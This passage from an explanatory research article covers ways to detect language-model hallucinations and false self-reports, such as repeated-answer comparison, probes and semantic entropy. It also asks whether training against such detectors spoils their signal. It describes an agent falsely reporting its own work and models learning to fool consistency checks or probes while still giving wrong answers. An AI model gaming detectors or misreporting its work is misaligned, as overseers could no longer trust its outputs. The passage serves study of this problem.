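Comparing repeated answers is a harder way to detect an agent's false reports about its own work. Somebody would have to run the whole job several times, and the runs might really differ. If the agent did the test in seven of ten runs and reported each run accurately, its reports would disagree even though all were true. A probe might do better, and Schmidt Sciences' call could produce evidence on that, but for now the agent's log is a more dependable check.

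### Does training on the signal spoil it?

A detector is useful only while its signal correlates with whether the model's answers are correct. If a developer rewards a model for consistent answers, the model could learn to give the same wrong answer every time. Semantic entropy would then fall to zero even though the answer was still wrong. Similarly, a model trained to score well on a probe might change its hidden states without correcting its answers.

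Some evidence suggests that training can damage these signals. Wei and colleagues took the most common answer from repeated attempts by the original Llama model on CRAG. With more attempts, hallucinations fell, while correct answers and abstentions rose. After ordinary training that rewarded only accuracy, the model almost never abstained, and extra attempts reduced hallucinations much less. With many attempts, it could hallucinate more than the original model did. GPT-4 also became less calibrated during reinforcement learning.

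But training that rewards abstention seems to have made high confidence a more reliable signal. TruthRL made Llama more confident overall, yet a smaller share of its highly confident answers were hallucinations. The damage in the other experiments may therefore come from rewarding guesses rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

None of these experiments trained a model against a detector and then checked whether the detector still worked, and as of December 2026 nobody seems to have published such a test for hallucination. The question is becoming practical because *CalibraRL* (2026) measures confidence in abstention training by the average probability of the tokens in an answer, which a model could raise by choosing more predictable words. A selector like the one Terven and colleagues built avoids this risk because training it does not change the answering model.
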